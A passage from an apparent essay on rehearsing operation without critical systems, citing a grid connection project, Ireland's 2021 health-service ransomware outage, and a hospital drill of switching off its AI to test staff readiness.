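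The rehearsal was a small part of the preparation. The three countries and the EU had spent about €1.6 billion on lines and grid-stabilising equipment, and the countries had a larger network to join. Their success does not show that rehearsals are enough, but waiting until the day itself to find out whether the equipment worked would have been reckless.

In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computers across the country after a ransomware attack. It had not rehearsed working without them. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled appointments, and the service took about four months to recover all its servers. An independent review found that it had been unprepared for an outage on that scale. Backup plans for satellite navigation would also need to be tested by operating without it.

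A short drill can mislead the people who run it. A hospital that announces it will switch off its AI next Tuesday can put its most experienced doctors on duty and postpone difficult cases, so it will learn only whether those doctors can manage for a day. To find out whether it could manage for a year, the hospital would have to give some of the work to staff who trained after the AI arrived.
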